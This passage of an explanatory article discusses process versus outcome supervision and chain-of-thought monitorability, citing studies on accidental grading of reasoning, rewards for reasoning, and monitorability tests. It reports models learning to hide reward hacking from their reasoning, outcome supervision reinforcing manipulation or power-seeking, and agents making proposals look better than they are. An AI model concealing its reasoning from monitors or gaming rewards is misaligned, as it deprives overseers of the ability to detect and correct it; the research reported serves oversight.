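A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, by contrast, still rewards outcomes, so it can give full credit to the false line "38 − 4 = 32" in the egg problem. It doesn't judge each step independently, as the safety argument requires.

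Outcome supervision could gradually reinforce small, unnoticed acts of manipulation or power-seeking because they help with the task. Byrnes accepts that foresight approval solves this problem, since the results of an action never affect the reward. However, the agent still learns to make proposals look better than they are, and it could still develop harmful goals that only affect its behaviour in new situations.

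Byrnes also expects this kind of supervision to make an AI much less capable. For instance, an agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To recognise that this question is more useful than a thousand similar ones, the supervisor would need to know much of what the agent has learned about the project. A good enough audit could take almost as much work as the project itself. This estimate assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and Byrnes warns that it may not apply to language models.

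### Reasoning as evidence

The case against rewarding the chain of thought is that people can learn more from reasoning that nobody has trained to look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who work at several AI companies and research institutes, make this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before producing the next token. For longer reasoning, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning it relies on appears in the text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

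When training rewards only the final answer, it shapes the chain of thought mainly to help reach that answer. The chain of thought may then contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the text and flag them. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheats. It doesn't require a complete record of the reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that doesn't write down 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the work.

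Rewarding a model's reasoning encourages it to write text that earns the reward, whether or not that text helps it find the answer. Suppose a model can work out, without writing anything, that 32 eggs are left. If a grader rewards correct steps, the model may learn to write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 4 = 32" even when those steps had no part in producing the answer. This does little harm in arithmetic, but it matters more if the grader rewards reasoning for seeming honest or harmless, because the model may learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can lead a model to hide that reasoning and keep misbehaving.

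Korbak and colleagues say process supervision might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They think developers might be justified in using it if it greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability.

### What happens when the reward depends on the reasoning?

Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly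 constant. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

Weaker pressure on the chain of thought may affect monitorability much less. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) largely agrees with this analysis but notes that a rare effect could escape detection.

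The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those and got a lower reward for it, that would be only 15 rollouts in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high). But leading companies train on so many rollouts that even this could teach a model to stop mentioning the goal, and a general test of monitorability might not detect the change. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something concerning.

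Rewarding the reasoning can also make it more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for its *mutual information* with the model's own output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If a safe reply and an unsafe one are equally likely, and the reasoning reveals which one the model will give, the mutual information is 1 bit. The method needs no labels and no monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models without this problem.

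How a reward affects oversight therefore depends on what it measures. A PRM trained on correctness rewards valid steps, whether or not they reveal anything about what the model will do next. It could affect monitorability differently from both a grader that penalises suspicious thoughts and the mutual-information reward.

### Is it enough to grade only the output?

A rubric judge that reads only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, but it still puts indirect pressure on it. The same model weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe another indirect route, through human ratings. If people see the chain of thought when they rate answers, it can influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can then pass the raters' preferences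 on to a policy, even if the reward model grades only answers.

Limits on reasoning length also matter because, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes, they give a model an incentive to reason less. Redwood Research thinks that indirect pressure from grading outputs, or from training new models on the outputs of older ones, may well affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning did.

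Grading only the final answer also loses the benefits of step feedback. One compromise would be to grade each step of the worked solution that the user will read, but not the private chain of thought before it. The solution steps would still get separate feedback, and any pressure on the private reasoning would be indirect.

### Will reasoning remain informative?

To measure monitorability, OpenAI built 13 tests. In some of them, researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. The score is

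g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every test, monitoring the chain of thought was much more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. Monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though it rose early in training. But the company's policy is not to grade the reasoning in such runs, so this result is weak evidence of how a PRM reward would affect monitorability.

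By November 2026, the outlook for monitoring chains of thought had worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Models built on base models that predict text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought. Although both measures are imperfect, OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

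Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that this control decreased quickly with more post-training, so the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model or the type of training. The evidence on written reasoning is more consistent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds that models built on better text predictors can do more without written reasoning.

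This shift may already be affecting released models. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text.

Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded therefore won't be enough to keep it informative. Step rewards may also become riskier as models improve. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning is freer to write whatever the grader rewards, whereas one that needs the reasoning would make mistakes if it changed the text freely.

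### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models, and kept it after discovering the accidental grading. Guan and colleagues describe the aim less strictly, as avoiding "strong" direct pressure. They say OpenAI will report monitorability results for its new frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

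In 2023, OpenAI presented rewards for reasoning steps as a safety benefit. Its position has since changed, partly because models now use the chain of thought differently. The steps that Lightman and colleagues graded were the worked solution itself, while current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before giving a separate answer.

Redwood Research reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the chain of thought. DeepSeek deliberately rewarded R1's chain of thought through a language reward.
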